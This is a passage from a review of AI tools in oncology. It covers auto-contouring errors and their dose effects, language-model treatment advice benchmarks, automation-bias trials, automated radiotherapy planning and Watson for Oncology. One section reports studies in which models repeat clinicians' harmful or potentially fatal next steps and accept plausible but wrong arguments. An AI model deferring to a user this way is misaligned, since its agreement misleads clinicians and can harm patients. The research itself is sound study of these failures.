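Here *vᵢ* is the fraction of the volume that receives dose *Dᵢ*, and *a* depends on the tissue. When *a* is 1, the result is the average dose. The more negative *a* is, the closer the result comes to the lowest dose in the volume. The Essen group's earlier study of bladder cancer, *Fractionation versus Adaptation for Compensation of Target Volume Changes*, uses an *a* of −20 for fairly aggressive tumours.

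Suppose that 95% of a target receives the full dose and 5% receives only 80% of it. With doses as fractions of the prescription and *a* = −20:

1. 0.8⁻²⁰ is about 86.7, so the underdosed part contributes 0.05 × 86.7 = 4.34.
2. The rest contributes 0.95 × 1 = 0.95, for a total of 5.29.
3. 5.29^(−1/20) is about 0.92.

The average dose is 99% of the prescription, but the equivalent dose is only 92%.

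This assumes that the same 5% is underdosed at every session, as happens when a clinician draws the outline once before treatment and the error goes uncorrected. If instead every part of the target were underdosed in 5% of sessions, each part would receive 99% of the dose in total, and the equivalent dose would also be 99%. Daily re-contouring can spread errors out in this way, but not if the software errs in the same place each time.

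Guberina and colleagues calculated the equivalent dose in the pieces of target that the worse program had left out. With a 3 mm safety margin around the outline, the dose was below 95% of the prescribed dose in 38% of these pieces. With the physicians' corrected consensus outline, this fell to 23%. Wider margins reduced it further, to 15% at 5 mm and 8% at 7 mm. The team concludes that margins should allow for errors that reviewers leave uncorrected. But a wider margin exposes more healthy tissue to radiation, which adaptive treatment is meant to avoid.

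The missed pieces were small, with a median of 1.4% of the target, which limits the harm to the target as a whole. The harm also depends on how far the dose to the missed piece falls short. By the formula above, if 1.4% of a target received only 80% of the dose, the equivalent dose for the whole target would be about 96%.

Software can also include tissue that does not belong in the target. Poel, Rüfenacht and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of random outliers in auto-segmented targets on radiotherapy treatment plans*, studied AI outlines of glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. They used five models, and a majority vote of the five, to outline 20 patients' tumours and the swelling around them. The resulting outlines also wrongly marked 1,887 separate areas elsewhere. Most of these disappeared when the team built the final targets, but 137 remained, in 56 of the 120 targets. They averaged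 about 1 cm³ and lay almost 4 cm from the tumour.

Common measures can miss such an island. A 1 cm³ island beside a perfectly outlined 100 cm³ target leaves the Dice coefficient at 0.995. If both are spheres, the island makes up about 4% of the total surface, so even the 95% Hausdorff distance misses it. Poel and colleagues made treatment plans for five of the affected targets. The islands did not reduce the dose to the tumour, but in three cases they clearly increased the dose to healthy brain. No clinician had reviewed these outlines. A reviewer might remove many of the islands, though some brain tumours have separate deposits that look similar.

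In the first of two tests of the effect on dose, Arjmandi and colleagues took plans made for the panel's outlines and calculated how well they covered each oncologist's outlines for nine patients. The prescription was 70 Gy. For the first oncologist, the dose that 95% of the target and its margin received fell to an average of 46 Gy with hand-drawn outlines and 59 Gy with edited ones. For the second, it fell to 57 Gy and 67 Gy. The edited outlines therefore looked better on dose even though they matched the panel's less well. They tended to be too small in the middle of the prostate, and a smaller outline is easier to cover even when it wrongly leaves out part of the prostate.

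The team then made a new plan for each outline, as a hospital would. All the plans met the hospital's dose criteria, with no clinically significant differences. These results do not show that the outlines were accurate, because a planner can fit the dose to almost any outline. If the outline omits part of the prostate, a plan can meet every criterion for the outline and still underdose the omitted part. Arjmandi and colleagues do not report the dose the new plans would have delivered to the panel's outline, which would have revealed any underdosing.

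A wrong outline can also hide an overdose. Tozuka and colleagues measured the pelvic radiation doses that 34 men had received, using both the clinicians' outlines and the software's unedited ones. The software's outlines more often made a dose limit appear broken when it was not. But for one man, they made the high dose to the rectum appear 4.25 Gy lower than it was, so the plan seemed to meet a limit it had broken.

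## Language models as advisers on treatment

Language models now give oncologists written treatment advice on almost any question, including many that nobody has tested them on. This advice is harder to check than an outline, at least part of which a reviewer can compare with the scan. One paragraph of advice may cover the choice of drug, its dose and what to do about failing kidneys, and the clinician often asks because she does not know the answer.

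### How oncologists use language models

Much of the use is clerical. *AI Is a Copilot, Not a Decision Maker, Oncology Panel Says* (Gallagher, 2026) reports one oncology executive's view that the clearest gains so far come from assembling information, such as finding the key detail in hundreds of pages of hospital notes. *Keeping Physicians in Charge of Oncology AI* (Gallagher and Blakely, 2026) gives transcription and medical record intake as examples of current uses.

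Fewer oncologists say they ask language models for advice about patients. Kaddu-Mulindwa, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Oncologists' knowledge, attitudes and needs about artificial intelligence in clinical oncology*, invited all 42 oncologists and oncology trainees in Luxembourg to complete a survey early that year. All 25 who replied had used a language model, but only five had used one to support clinical decisions. *Current practices and perceptions of ChatGPT in gynecologic oncology* describes a 2025 survey of 111 professionals, mostly in Türkiye. Of these, 52.3% used ChatGPT to summarise literature and 17.1% used it directly in clinical work.

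Those figures may already be out of date. In October 2026 JAMA published a study of OpenEvidence, a platform that answers clinicians' questions from published research. The platform's monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* (2026). Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026) reports that about a third of physicians' questions concerned treatment and management, and fewer than one in seven concerned diagnosis. Clinicians often asked about specialties other than their own, where they are least able to recognise a wrong answer. The share of such questions ranged from 35% in one specialty to 88% in emergency medicine.

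The JAMA study covered all specialties and did not measure whether the answers were right. Three of its authors work for OpenEvidence. An accompanying editorial, which the French-language article *OpenEvidence* (2026) summarises, warned that the platform may cite a source that it has misinterpreted or that does not apply to the patient.

Companies are also building these models into the software that oncologists already use. AJMC's *OneOncology Partners With OpenEvidence to Give Physicians Access Within Clinical Workflows* (2026) describes an agreement to embed OpenEvidence in software for a US network with 565 care locations. ASCO AI in Oncology's *New EHR Connection Allows Clinicians to Query Patient Charts Through ChatGPT* (2026) reports that since September, clinicians have been able to query patients' records through a version of ChatGPT for healthcare.

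### A benchmark in endometrial cancer

The European Society for Medical Oncology's *ESMO guidance on the use of Large Language Models in Clinical Practice* warns against unsupervised or unvalidated use of these models. Validation is still limited, though, and *Artificial Intelligence Language Models in Oncology* describes most studies in the field as proof-of-concept evaluations.

One of the newest comparisons concerns endometrial cancer, which starts in the lining of the womb. After surgery, clinicians use the cancer's stage and risk group to decide on further treatment. In *Head-to-Head Benchmarking of Three LLMs in Endometrial Cancer Decision-Making* (2026), ASCO AI in Oncology describes an Italian team's test of three models on 35 invented cases in March 2026. Two specialists wrote the cases and set the reference answers from the 2025 European guideline. An answer scored 2 if the treatment,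 stage and risk group were all right, 1 if only the treatment was fully right, and 0 if the treatment was wrong.

| | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | GPT-5.3 Instant | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Answers scoring 2 | 65.7% | 2.9% | 8.6% |
| Median score | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Answers with a major safety issue | 22.9% | 48.6% | 54.3% |
| Noticed that decisive information was missing | 5 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 |

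GPT-5.3 Instant did better than the first row suggests. Its median of 1 means that at least half of its answers recommended the right treatment, usually with a mistake in the stage or risk group. The third row matters more to patients because it counts advice that could plausibly lead to meaningful overtreatment, undertreatment or other inappropriate care.

The team then gave the models the full guideline and retested them on the 12 cases on which no model had scored 2. Answers with major safety issues fell from eight to zero for Gemini and from ten to four for Claude, but stayed at five for GPT. Some improvement might have occurred on any second attempt, because the team chose cases that had gone badly. But a fall from eight to zero is too large to attribute to that alone, and it suggests that some of the dangerous advice came from lacking the current guideline.

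All three companies have since released stronger models, and even in March, Instant and Flash-Lite were their makers' faster, lighter models. These percentages therefore do not describe the best advice available in December 2026. Still, an oncologist cannot have calibrated trust in "AI" as a whole, because on the same 35 cases one product gave unsafe advice less than half as often as another. If a clinician switched between those two products without adjusting her trust, it would be badly calibrated for at least one of them.

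The benchmark also omits the hardest treatment decisions, because the two experts took their reference answers from a guideline and so tested only cases the guideline covers.

### Wrong advice and AI-trained physicians

Benchmarks measure the model alone. In 2025, Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial in Pakistan to test how wrong advice from a language model affects physicians' diagnoses (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate the models' output critically. Each had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o (an older OpenAI model) or conventional resources. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

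Physicians who received error-free advice averaged 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who received some wrong advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the planted errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, scores in those cases fell by about 28 points.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that the result shows the effect of wrong information from any source, and that a misleading note from a colleague might have done the same damage. In the diagnostic experiment that Sánchez describes, wrong advice attributed to a human expert did similar harm, which supports their argument. The trial also had no group that worked without advice, so it cannot show whether flawed advice made physicians do worse than they would have done alone.

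The reply weakens the claim that physicians defer to AI in particular. The practical danger remains much the same, because a patient whose doctor is misled by AI is no better off if a colleague's error would have misled the doctor too. A model's error may also reach every clinician who asks a similar question, whereas a colleague's misleading note affects one patient.

The trial shows that physicians were still susceptible after 20 hours of training. It does not show that the training failed, because it had no untrained physicians for comparison.

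### Mistakes that physicians make without the AI

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) included the comparison that Qazi and colleagues lacked. Thirteen family doctors in Madrid held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, again to reach a diagnosis. An AI assistant listened to every consultation and produced suggestions. The researchers showed these to the doctors in 140 consultations, chosen at random, and hid them in the other 120.

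| Doctor's first diagnosis matched the AI's suggestion | Suggestion visible | Suggestion hidden |
|---|---:|---:|
| When the suggestion was wrong | 29 of 51 (57%) | 19 of 47 (40%) |
| When the suggestion was right | 73 of 89 (82%) | 47 of 73 (64%) |

The second column shows that doctors who could not see the AI's wrong suggestions still matched them 40% of the time. The doctor and the AI had heard the same patient, and a misleading account could have misled both. At a 40% rate, about 21 of the 29 matches among doctors who saw the wrong suggestions would have happened anyway, leaving about eight that the display may have caused. Without the second column, all 29 would look like automation bias.

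Even those eight are uncertain, because the difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.09). The adjusted estimate was 17 percentage points more matches, with a plausible range from 3 points fewer to 37 points more. The trial does not show that the display was harmless either, because a trial with only 98 wrong suggestions could easily miss a real effect.

In the second row of the table, seeing a suggestion raised the matching rate by about 18 points when the suggestion was right and 16 points when it was wrong. On these small numbers, the doctors seem to have accepted good and bad suggestions almost equally readily, as a clinician who follows a model indiscriminately would.

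The doctors still gained from using the AI, because its suggestions were right more often than wrong. They could submit up to three diagnoses, and these included the correct one in 75% of consultations with the AI and 65% without it. For the first diagnosis alone, the gain was smaller and inconclusive (56% with the AI and 51% without it).

The AI appeared to help most in the hardest quarter of cases, by 44 points, and to do slight harm in the easiest. But Cusacovich and colleagues had sorted the cases by how well unassisted doctors did on them, so the easiest cases left almost no room for improvement, and chance would exaggerate the contrast. The researchers also barred the doctors from using any other reference, which favors the AI in the comparison. The authors' affiliations include the company that makes the assistant.

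### Trust in systems that show their searches

Some newer systems are agentic, meaning they can run tools such as a literature search or a clinical calculator while working on a question, and display the results. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*, Yan, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked whether physicians trust such systems more. Three physicians assessed answers to 315 cases with images, mostly from examinations and textbooks; 115 of the cases concerned treatment. The answers came from OpenAI's o3 with its tools, o3 without them, and the older GPT-4o.

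In one case, a woman with a dangerously fast heartbeat also had asthma. Without tools, the model recommended adenosine, the standard drug. With tools, it searched for a guideline, found that adenosine was unsafe in asthma, and recommended verapamil, which matched the reference answer. A physician could follow each step and check the guideline.

The physicians preferred the reasoning of the version with tools in 84.1% of all cases and 89.6% of treatment cases. A second AI model marked that version's answers and found the reference answer in only 34.9% of them. Yan and colleagues report that physicians ranked 49 of the 205 wrong answers first (23.9%), and call this overreliance. By the same figures, physicians ranked 105 of the 110 right answers first, so their preferences did follow accuracy, but nearly a third of the answers they ranked first were wrong.

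The rankings do not show whether the physicians would have relied on the answers they put first. The physicians had to rank all three answers, so one would come first even if all were wrong. They treated no patients and did not record decisions of their own that the advice could change.

The forced ranking also distorts the comparison between the two versions of o3. Physicians gave a lower rank to 52.9% of the correct answers from the version without tools and to 4.6% of those from the version with tools. Yan and colleagues interpret this as a large reduction in misplaced distrust. But when both versions were right, only one could be ranked first, so a physician who believed both would still have appeared to distrust one.

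When physicians preferred the version with tools, the most common reason was that it cited literature or guidelines (119 of 265 cases). In 15 of the 50 cases where physicians rejected its reasoning, it had found relevant evidence but misapplied it. That count includes only the errors physicians noticed, and a real guideline applied to the wrong patient is easy to miss, especially for a clinician working outside her specialty.

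### When the model has seen the clinician's opinion

Clinicians can also influence a model's advice. An oncologist who is leaning towards chemotherapy may say so when asking a model about a patient. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) studied this influence in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, using 61 difficult published cases and 21 configurations of eight models. Each model answered first without clinician input, then again with a clinician's list of possible diagnoses and next steps and an instruction to carry out its own analysis.

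Despite that instruction, the models' answers moved towards the clinician's. The share of answers with at least three of the clinician's next steps rose from 20.3% to 53.8%. When the clinician's list was expert, the models listed the correct diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often, partly because they could copy it. When the clinician's list left out the correct diagnosis, the models included it 5.4 percentage points less often than when they worked alone.

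Some of the misleading lists contained harmful next steps, which clinicians had graded by how much harm they could cause. GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of the potentially fatal steps in at least one of 20 attempts. GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting repeated 25.9%, and Gemini 3 Pro at its highest repeated 11.1%. These rates look high because a single repetition was enough to count. When Lopez and colleagues counted only steps that appeared in more than half of the attempts, the average rate across all the models fell from 32.1% to 5.3%.

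However, models that resist bad suggestions can also resist good ones. In a second experiment, the clinician argued for a particular diagnosis. GPT-4o accepted a correct argument in 100% of the cases it had got wrong, and a plausible but wrong argument in 97% of those it had got right. The versions of GPT-5 that reasoned at length accepted only 6–7% of the wrong arguments, but also only 26–28% of the correct ones. All these models are older than the best available in December 2026, and newer ones may behave differently.

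GPT-4o's agreement in that experiment was almost no evidence that the clinician was right, because the model also agreed when the clinician was wrong. Agreement is evidence for a plan only if the model would have been less likely to agree with a bad one. Suppose an oncologist's plan is right 70% of the time, and we compare a model that has not seen the plan with one that has (all numbers are invented).

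| | Has not seen her plan | Has seen her plan |
|---|---:|---:|
| Agrees when she is right | 80% | 95% |
| Agrees when she is wrong | 20% | 80% |
| Chance she is right if it agrees | 90% | 73% |
| Chance she is right if it disagrees | 37% | 37% |

Agreement from the first model raises the clinician's chance of being right from 70% to 90%, whereas agreement from the second raises it only to 73%. She may feel equally reassured by both. In this example, an objection is equally strong evidence from either model, but the second model, which has seen her plan, objects in about 10% of cases, compared with 38% for the first. She has good reason to look again if a model that usually agrees with her objects.

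Lopez and colleagues suggest asking a language model for an independent answer before sharing one's own reasoning. This keeps the clinician from influencing the model's answer, but the answer may anchor her own judgment. She can avoid both problems by writing down her plan first and leaving it out of the question. Keeping the plan from the model may become harder as models gain access to patients' records, since her earlier notes may already contain it. Even when the model answers independently, its agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems if she and the model have learned the same mistakes.

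When a clinician does share her reasoning with a model, admitting doubt may help. Three models repeated mildly and moderately harmful steps less often when told that the clinician was not confident or was inexperienced, and they still benefited from expert input. These statements did not reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous steps.

### Evidence that the advice helps

The best evidence on management decisions comes from a Stanford-led randomised trial that Ethan Goh and colleagues published in 2025. They gave 92 physicians five cases based on real patients and revealed the information in stages. Physicians who could use GPT-4 as well as conventional resources scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those with conventional resources alone, but spent about two minutes longer on each case. The comparison group could look things up, unlike in Cusacovich and colleagues' trial,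 so the gain is more likely to reflect what the model added to ordinary practice.

Results have been less encouraging for diagnosis. Cusacovich and colleagues cite an earlier trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, even though the model did well by itself. This looks like underreliance, since the physicians gained little from a model that could give good advice. They may also have asked poor questions and so never seen the good answer.

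Later models outperformed physicians by a wider margin. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes a study in the journal Science by researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 matched and often outperformed doctors in diagnosis and in decisions about managing patients' care. Some of the cases came from real emergency patients. In one, the model correctly suspected from the records that lupus was causing the patient's symptoms. Epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) recommends treating o1 as an adjunct until researchers have tested such models prospectively.

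Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) presents another study, which Science published in October 2026. The company's system, MAI-DxO, asked questions and ordered tests step by step, as a doctor would. On very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, it reached the right diagnosis 83% of the time, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80% and the physicians 47%. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the test was a simulation and did not measure patient outcomes.

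Differences this large make underreliance harmful. Suppose a physician and a model had accuracies of 36% and 83% on the same 100 cases. The physician could be right in at most 17 cases where the model was wrong, and the model would then be right in 64 where she was wrong. When only one of them was right, it would be the model at least 79% of the time (64 of 81). Following the model would therefore be justified even if a harmful change of decision did three times as much harm as a helpful one did good.

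Hospitals usually send very hard cases to specialists, and an oncologist treating her own kind of cancer would probably do better than the generalists in Microsoft's study. Suppose she was right in 80 of the 100 cases and the model was still right in 83. In the cases where only one of them was right, it might be the model as little as 54% of the time (20 of 37). It could then make sense for a generalist to defer to the model almost completely, but for her to do little more than take a second look when it disagrees with her.

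## AI planning tools in clinical use and patient outcomes

Most clinicians in the experiments above knew that no patient would receive the treatment they chose. In radiotherapy, though, AI has influenced real treatments for years. ASTRO (2026), the US professional society for radiation oncology, says that anyone practising in the field is "almost certainly using AI". Some hospitals have measured how often their staff accept these tools' output and how much of it they change, but far fewer have measured patient outcomes.

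### A machine's plan against a planner's

Princess Margaret Cancer Centre in Toronto was one of the first hospitals to treat patients with machine-made plans. McIntosh, Conroy and colleagues (2021), in *Clinical integration of machine learning for curative-intent radiation treatment*, tested a program that plans radiotherapy for prostate cancer. It was trained on the plans of 99 earlier patients. For each new patient, it found the most similar earlier patients and calculated a dose distribution from theirs.

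A radiation therapist also made a plan in the usual way. An oncologist then judged whether each plan was acceptable and chose one. In the first phase, the patients had already been treated, so the choice did not affect their care. In the second phase, the patient received the chosen plan.

| | Simulated phase | Live phase |
|---|---:|---:|
| Patients | 50 | 50 |
| Oncologists | 7 | 9 |
| Machine's plan acceptable | 92% | 86% |
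| Machine's plan chosen | 83% | 61% |
| Better of the two plans chosen | 85% | 72% |
| Machine's plan chosen when it was the better one | 92% | 71% |

The AI-generated plans were almost as acceptable in the live phase as in the earlier one, but oncologists chose them much less often. This drop does not necessarily mean that doctors distrust AI once a patient's health is at stake. McIntosh and colleagues hid the origin of the plans in both phases, so an oncologist who distrusted AI could only guess which plan to avoid.

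*AI for Radiation Therapy Works, but Is it Fully Trusted?* (Bassett, 2021) reports that when oncologists chose the worse plan, their preference for machine or human plans was linked to where they thought the plan had come from. Some may therefore have let a plan's presumed source influence their choice. Two of the nine oncologists accounted for most of the preference for human plans. If those two were not among the seven who took part in the simulated phase, some of the later fall in preference for machine plans reflects the change in participants rather than oncologists changing their minds. The guesses about source are also hard to interpret, because liking a plan may lead an oncologist to assume that a colleague made it.

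According to Ridley's *Will physicians trust radiation therapy planned by AI?*, the researchers blamed a "change in the perception and preference of the treating physician". Thomas Purdie, the study's senior author, gave a simpler explanation in Borfitz's *AI-Generated Treatment Planning Algorithm Meets Real-World Medicine* (2021). He thought that when the two plans were of similar quality, physicians went back to the kind they had used before. This explanation doesn't depend on physicians' opinions of AI. An outside oncologist whom Bassett interviewed added that experience of how similar patients fared can be a good reason to prefer a plan that looks less perfect.

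UroToday's *ASTRO 2022* (2022), which covers a talk by one of the study's authors, reports that the machine's plan was the better one in about 80% of cases in both phases. Combined with the last two rows of the table, this implies that for every 100 patients in the simulated phase, the oncologists rejected a better machine plan about 6 times and accepted a worse one about 9 times. In the live phase, the figures were about 23 and 5. The change was therefore mostly towards underreliance. "Better" here means a closer fit to clinical guidelines, so a patient given the other plan may have done just as well.

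The hospital adopted the program despite this reluctance. According to *AI outperforms humans in creating cancer treatments but do doctors trust it?* (2021), a statement from the hospital network UHN, most of its prostate patients soon received machine-made plans. The software took about six months to build, but making everyone comfortable with it took more than two years. UroToday reports that about 80% of the plans chosen for over 100 later patients were machine-made. It also reports that each of these patients had two machine-made plans, which would have made a machine-made plan more likely to be chosen. Two of the study's authors receive royalties from the company that licensed the technology.

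### Later studies of automated plans

*A blinded clinical study* (van Bruggen, van Dijk and colleagues, 2023), from Groningen, also found that reviewers preferred automated plans less often in live use. It compared automated and manual proton therapy plans for throat cancer. Reviewers preferred the automated plan for all 10 past patients but for only 5 of 8 current ones. With 18 patients in total, chance could easily explain the difference.

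The Toronto hospital later tested a similar program on brain tumours. In *A Prospective Study of Machine Learning-Assisted Radiotherapy Planning* (Tsang, Tsui and colleagues, 2024), oncologists compared one machine-made plan with one or two manual plans for each of 61 patients, again without being told which was which. They chose the machine's plan for 36.1% of patients, about what would be expected if they had no preference, since 34.5% of all the plans were machine-made. They guessed the machine's plan correctly 28 times out of 58, compared with about 20 expected by chance, so oncologists may sometimes be able to recognise a machine-made plan even when its origin is hidden.

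The program's plans gave healthy brain tissue about 1 Gy less radiation on average and took 46 minutes less to make. But Tsang and colleagues excluded patients whose tumours extended outside the skull, because the program had no such patients in its training data and could not plan for them. The study therefore provides little evidence about how oncologists would treat the program's advice on an under-represented patient.

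Reviewers who prefer the conventional plan may have good reasons. In *Prospective blinded clinical evaluation of a fully automated workflow for prostate radiotherapy*, Neugebauer, Bolten and colleagues (2026) tested software in Heidelberg that drew the outlines and produced the plan in 9 minutes instead of 87. Reviewers who did not know the plans' origin found 19 of the 22 automated plans acceptable. However, they preferred the automated plan for only four patients and the conventional plan for 11, considered the two equivalent for six, and rejected both for one.

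The main reason was that the software drew smaller targets, with a median volume of 54 cm³ compared with 68 cm³. It used only the planning CT, while clinicians could also consult an MRI scan for 10 patients and a specialised PET scan for five. All 22 automated plans covered their own targets well, which is easier when the target is small. Neugebauer and colleagues note that a smaller outline is not necessarily worse, but warn that it could leave part of the tumour underdosed. So reviewers who did not choose the software's plan did not necessarily distrust the software.

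The largest of these studies, *Clinical implementation of an automated VMAT treatment planning script* (Kovalchuk, Dong and colleagues, 2026), compared 500 head and neck plans that Stanford's planners had made by hand with 500 that a program made in routine use after April 2020. The automated plans covered the tumour equally well and reduced the average maximum dose to the brainstem by 3.6 Gy and the average dose to the salivary gland nearest the tumour by 3.9 Gy.

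Those reductions are useful if the program caused them, but the two groups were treated in different years and differed slightly in age and sex, and other changes in practice could have contributed. The second group included only automated plans, so it may be missing difficult patients for whom staff went back to manual planning. Kovalchuk and colleagues report doses, but not symptoms, survival, or how often physicians rejected the program's plans.

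### How much clinicians edit once a tool is in use

Hospitals can measure reliance more directly with contouring software, by comparing the software's outline with the one the clinic used. *Human factors in the clinical implementation of deep learning-based automated contouring* (Abdulkadir, Luximon and colleagues, 2023) reports this comparison for the first 30 patients after a clinic introduced software that outlines pelvic organs on MRI scans.

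| | Slices left unedited |
|---|---:|
| Right femoral head (top of the thigh bone) | 96.2% |
| Left femoral head | 95.4% |
| Rectum | 68.2% |
| Bladder | 59.5% |

These percentages alone do not show that planners relied on the software too much, because the femoral heads have clear edges and there may have been nothing to correct. The change in the clinic's rectum outlines is a stronger sign of overreliance. In 20 earlier cases, the software's outlines matched the reference ones with a median Dice coefficient of 0.87. Once planners began with the software's outline, its match with their final version rose to 0.98. They probably accepted many small differences from what they would have drawn from scratch.

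To find out whether this made the outlines worse, three expert planners drew the organs from scratch for 10 patients treated before the software arrived and 10 treated afterwards. After the change, the clinic's outlines matched the experts' more closely for the femoral heads (agreement rose from 0.91 to 0.93) and slightly less closely for the rectum (0.88 to 0.85). The change for the rectum was not statistically significant, but it fits the pattern in Arjmandi and colleagues' prostate study, where software helped least with the structures it outlined least well.

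An experienced planner also checked the outlines used for treatment for errors that could affect the dose. The planner found deviations in four slices from two patients and judged all four to be of low clinical significance. Abdulkadir and colleagues conclude that automation bias occurred but did little damage to the treatment plans. This is reassuring for these organs, but the finding does not extend to tumour targets, which the software did not draw.

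Reviewers may also have been most attentive with the first 30 patients. In *Detecting Automation Bias in AI Autocontouring*, Doolan, Karousiou and colleagues monitored more than 400 patients at a cancer centre in Cyprus during 2023 and 2024. They compared how much four radiographers edited the software's organ outlines with how much staff had edited them during commissioning, the testing a hospital does before it puts a system into use. They measured editing with the surface Dice coefficient, the share of the original and edited outlines' surfaces that lie within a small distance of each other. A higher score means less editing.

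For 13 of the 14 structures, the radiographers edited less in routine use than staff had during commissioning. For the brain, only one of the four radiographers still made corrections similar to those made during commissioning. In July 2024, Doolan and colleagues showed the radiographers these results. Over the next ten days, one radiographer's average score fell from 0.95 to 0.66, meaning the share of the surface they changed rose from about a twentieth to about a third.

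The feedback may have altered behaviour, but it is unclear whether it improved the outlines. Nobody drew an independent reference outline, so the extra edits could have been overdue corrections, needless changes by someone who knew that colleagues were watching, or both. The fall in editing was also observed in only one person over ten days. Such monitoring takes little extra work because the hospital already stores both outlines, and a manager can use it to decide where to look. The hospital would also need outlines drawn from scratch for a sample of patients, as in Abdulkadir and colleagues' audit, to establish whether less editing means too much reliance.

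### Watson for Oncology

The best-known commercial failure in this field is Watson for Oncology, a program that recommended treatments, mostly drugs, for individual patients. IBM sold it to hospitals around the world. In 2018, the medical news site STAT obtained parts of two internal IBM presentations from 2017. Its article *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018) reports that IBM's specialists and customers had found "multiple examples" of unsafe and incorrect recommendations.

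According to the presentations, the main problem was the program's training. Doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York had invented cases for the program to learn from, 635 for lung cancer and only 106 for ovarian cancer. One or two doctors set the recommendations for each type of cancer, so the program reproduced their preferences, which sometimes differed from national guidelines.

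In one example, the program recommended chemotherapy with bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man who had lung cancer and severe bleeding. Bevacizumab carries a warning that it can cause fatal haemorrhage. Memorial Sloan Kettering told STAT that it believed this was a system test and not advice about a real patient.

STAT found no mention of patient harm in the documents about IBM's Watson. Morris (2018), in *Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM's Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds*, states that no patients were harmed. The documents cannot support that claim, because they were presentations about the product's faults, not a review of what happened to patients at the 230 hospitals using it. The AI Incident Database, a public register that reproduces STAT's article, lists the case as criticism of allegedly unsafe advice.

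Many clinicians seem to have noticed that IBM's program was poor, which would have limited any harm. A doctor at a Florida hospital told IBM, "We can't use it for most cases". Studies that IBM and its partners published showed high agreement between the program and oncologists, but the design of the studies made negative findings unlikely, according to one of their own presentations.

*Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and a Multidisciplinary Clinical Decision-Making Team* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2020) appears to link the program's advice to survival among 235 patients in China with stomach cancer. Patients whose treatment matched Watson's advice survived an average of 30.0 months, compared with 16.4 months for the rest. After adjustment for stage and two other factors, their death rate was still about 63% lower.

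This does not show that following Watson saved lives, because the researchers entered the patients' details into the program only after a tumour board had chosen the treatments. The difference is also implausibly large for a treatment effect. About half of the mismatched patients (55 of 107) had received a drug combination common in China that Watson did not offer, and Tian and colleagues describe it as similarly safe and effective. Confounding is a more likely explanation. Only 8% of the mismatched patients had early disease (stage I or II), compared with 21% of the matched ones, and adjusting for four broad stages may not fully account for that difference.

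### What trials have measured in patients

Studies that follow patients forward in time remain rare. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence (AI) applications for use in cancer pathways*, Macheka, Ng and colleagues (2024) searched for prospective studies of AI in cancer care after diagnosis, published between 2013 and May 2023. They narrowed 12,457 publications to 15. Several of the 15 measured planning time, dose or the accuracy of a prediction. In one, advice from a program changed the treatment decisions for 5% of breast cancer patients, but this doesn't show whether the new decisions were better.

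Some studies came closer to measuring the effects of clinicians' reliance on AI. Researchers in the US gave clinicians a model's predictions of which patients were likely to die within 180 days. Conversations about patients' wishes in serious illness rose from 3.4% to 13.5%, and drug treatment near the end of life fell from 10.4% to 7.5%. Clinicians were evidently acting on the predictions. This could have spared correctly identified patients futile treatment, but it might also have led wrongly identified patients to stop a useful drug too soon, and the averages do not separate these two outcomes.

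The clearest benefit to patients came from SHIELD-RT, a randomised trial at Duke University in 2019. Hong, Eclov and colleagues (2022), in *Implementation of machine learning in the clinic*, explain how it worked. Each week, a model used health records to estimate which patients starting radiotherapy had more than a 10% risk of needing emergency or hospital care. The researchers then randomly assigned these high-risk patients either to the usual weekly check-up or to a compulsory second one each week. Emergency visits and admissions fell from 22.3% to 12.3%. (Macheka and colleagues mistakenly assessed the trial as non-randomised and marked it down for confounding.)

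SHIELD-RT tested the effect of extra check-ups on patients whom the model had identified as high-risk. Both groups consisted of such patients, so the trial cannot show whether the model picked them better than an oncologist would have. The trial also did not test clinicians' trust in the model, and clinicians had little chance to rely on it too much or too little. Therapists at the treatment machine received an alert to send the patient for a second check-up, and patients completed 444 of the 557 that were due. Patients usually missed a check-up because someone had overlooked the alert or forgotten the appointment, rather than because a doctor had disagreed with the prediction.

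Clinicians could still come to rely too much on such a system. If they believed the model identified everyone at risk, they might pay less attention to patients it had not selected. The trial lasted only six months, and Hong and colleagues mention automation bias as a risk of longer use.

As Macheka and colleagues describe them, none of the 15 studies measured whether patients died sooner or suffered more injury because clinicians trusted a tool too much or too little. The later planning studies from Toronto, Heidelberg and Stanford did not measure this either. Incident reports are a poor substitute because someone has to recognise an error before reporting it. If the software leaves out part of a tumour and the reviewer does not notice, a recurrence there looks much like any other.

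### A trial of reliance itself

To measure such harm, researchers would have to randomise how clinicians use a tool as well as whether they have it. At hospitals with contouring software, for example, they could assign patients to three groups. In the first, the oncologist would edit the software's target, as is usual. In the second, she would draw her own target before seeing the software's, then reconcile the two. In the third, she would work without the software, and comparing this group with the others would show whether the software helped.

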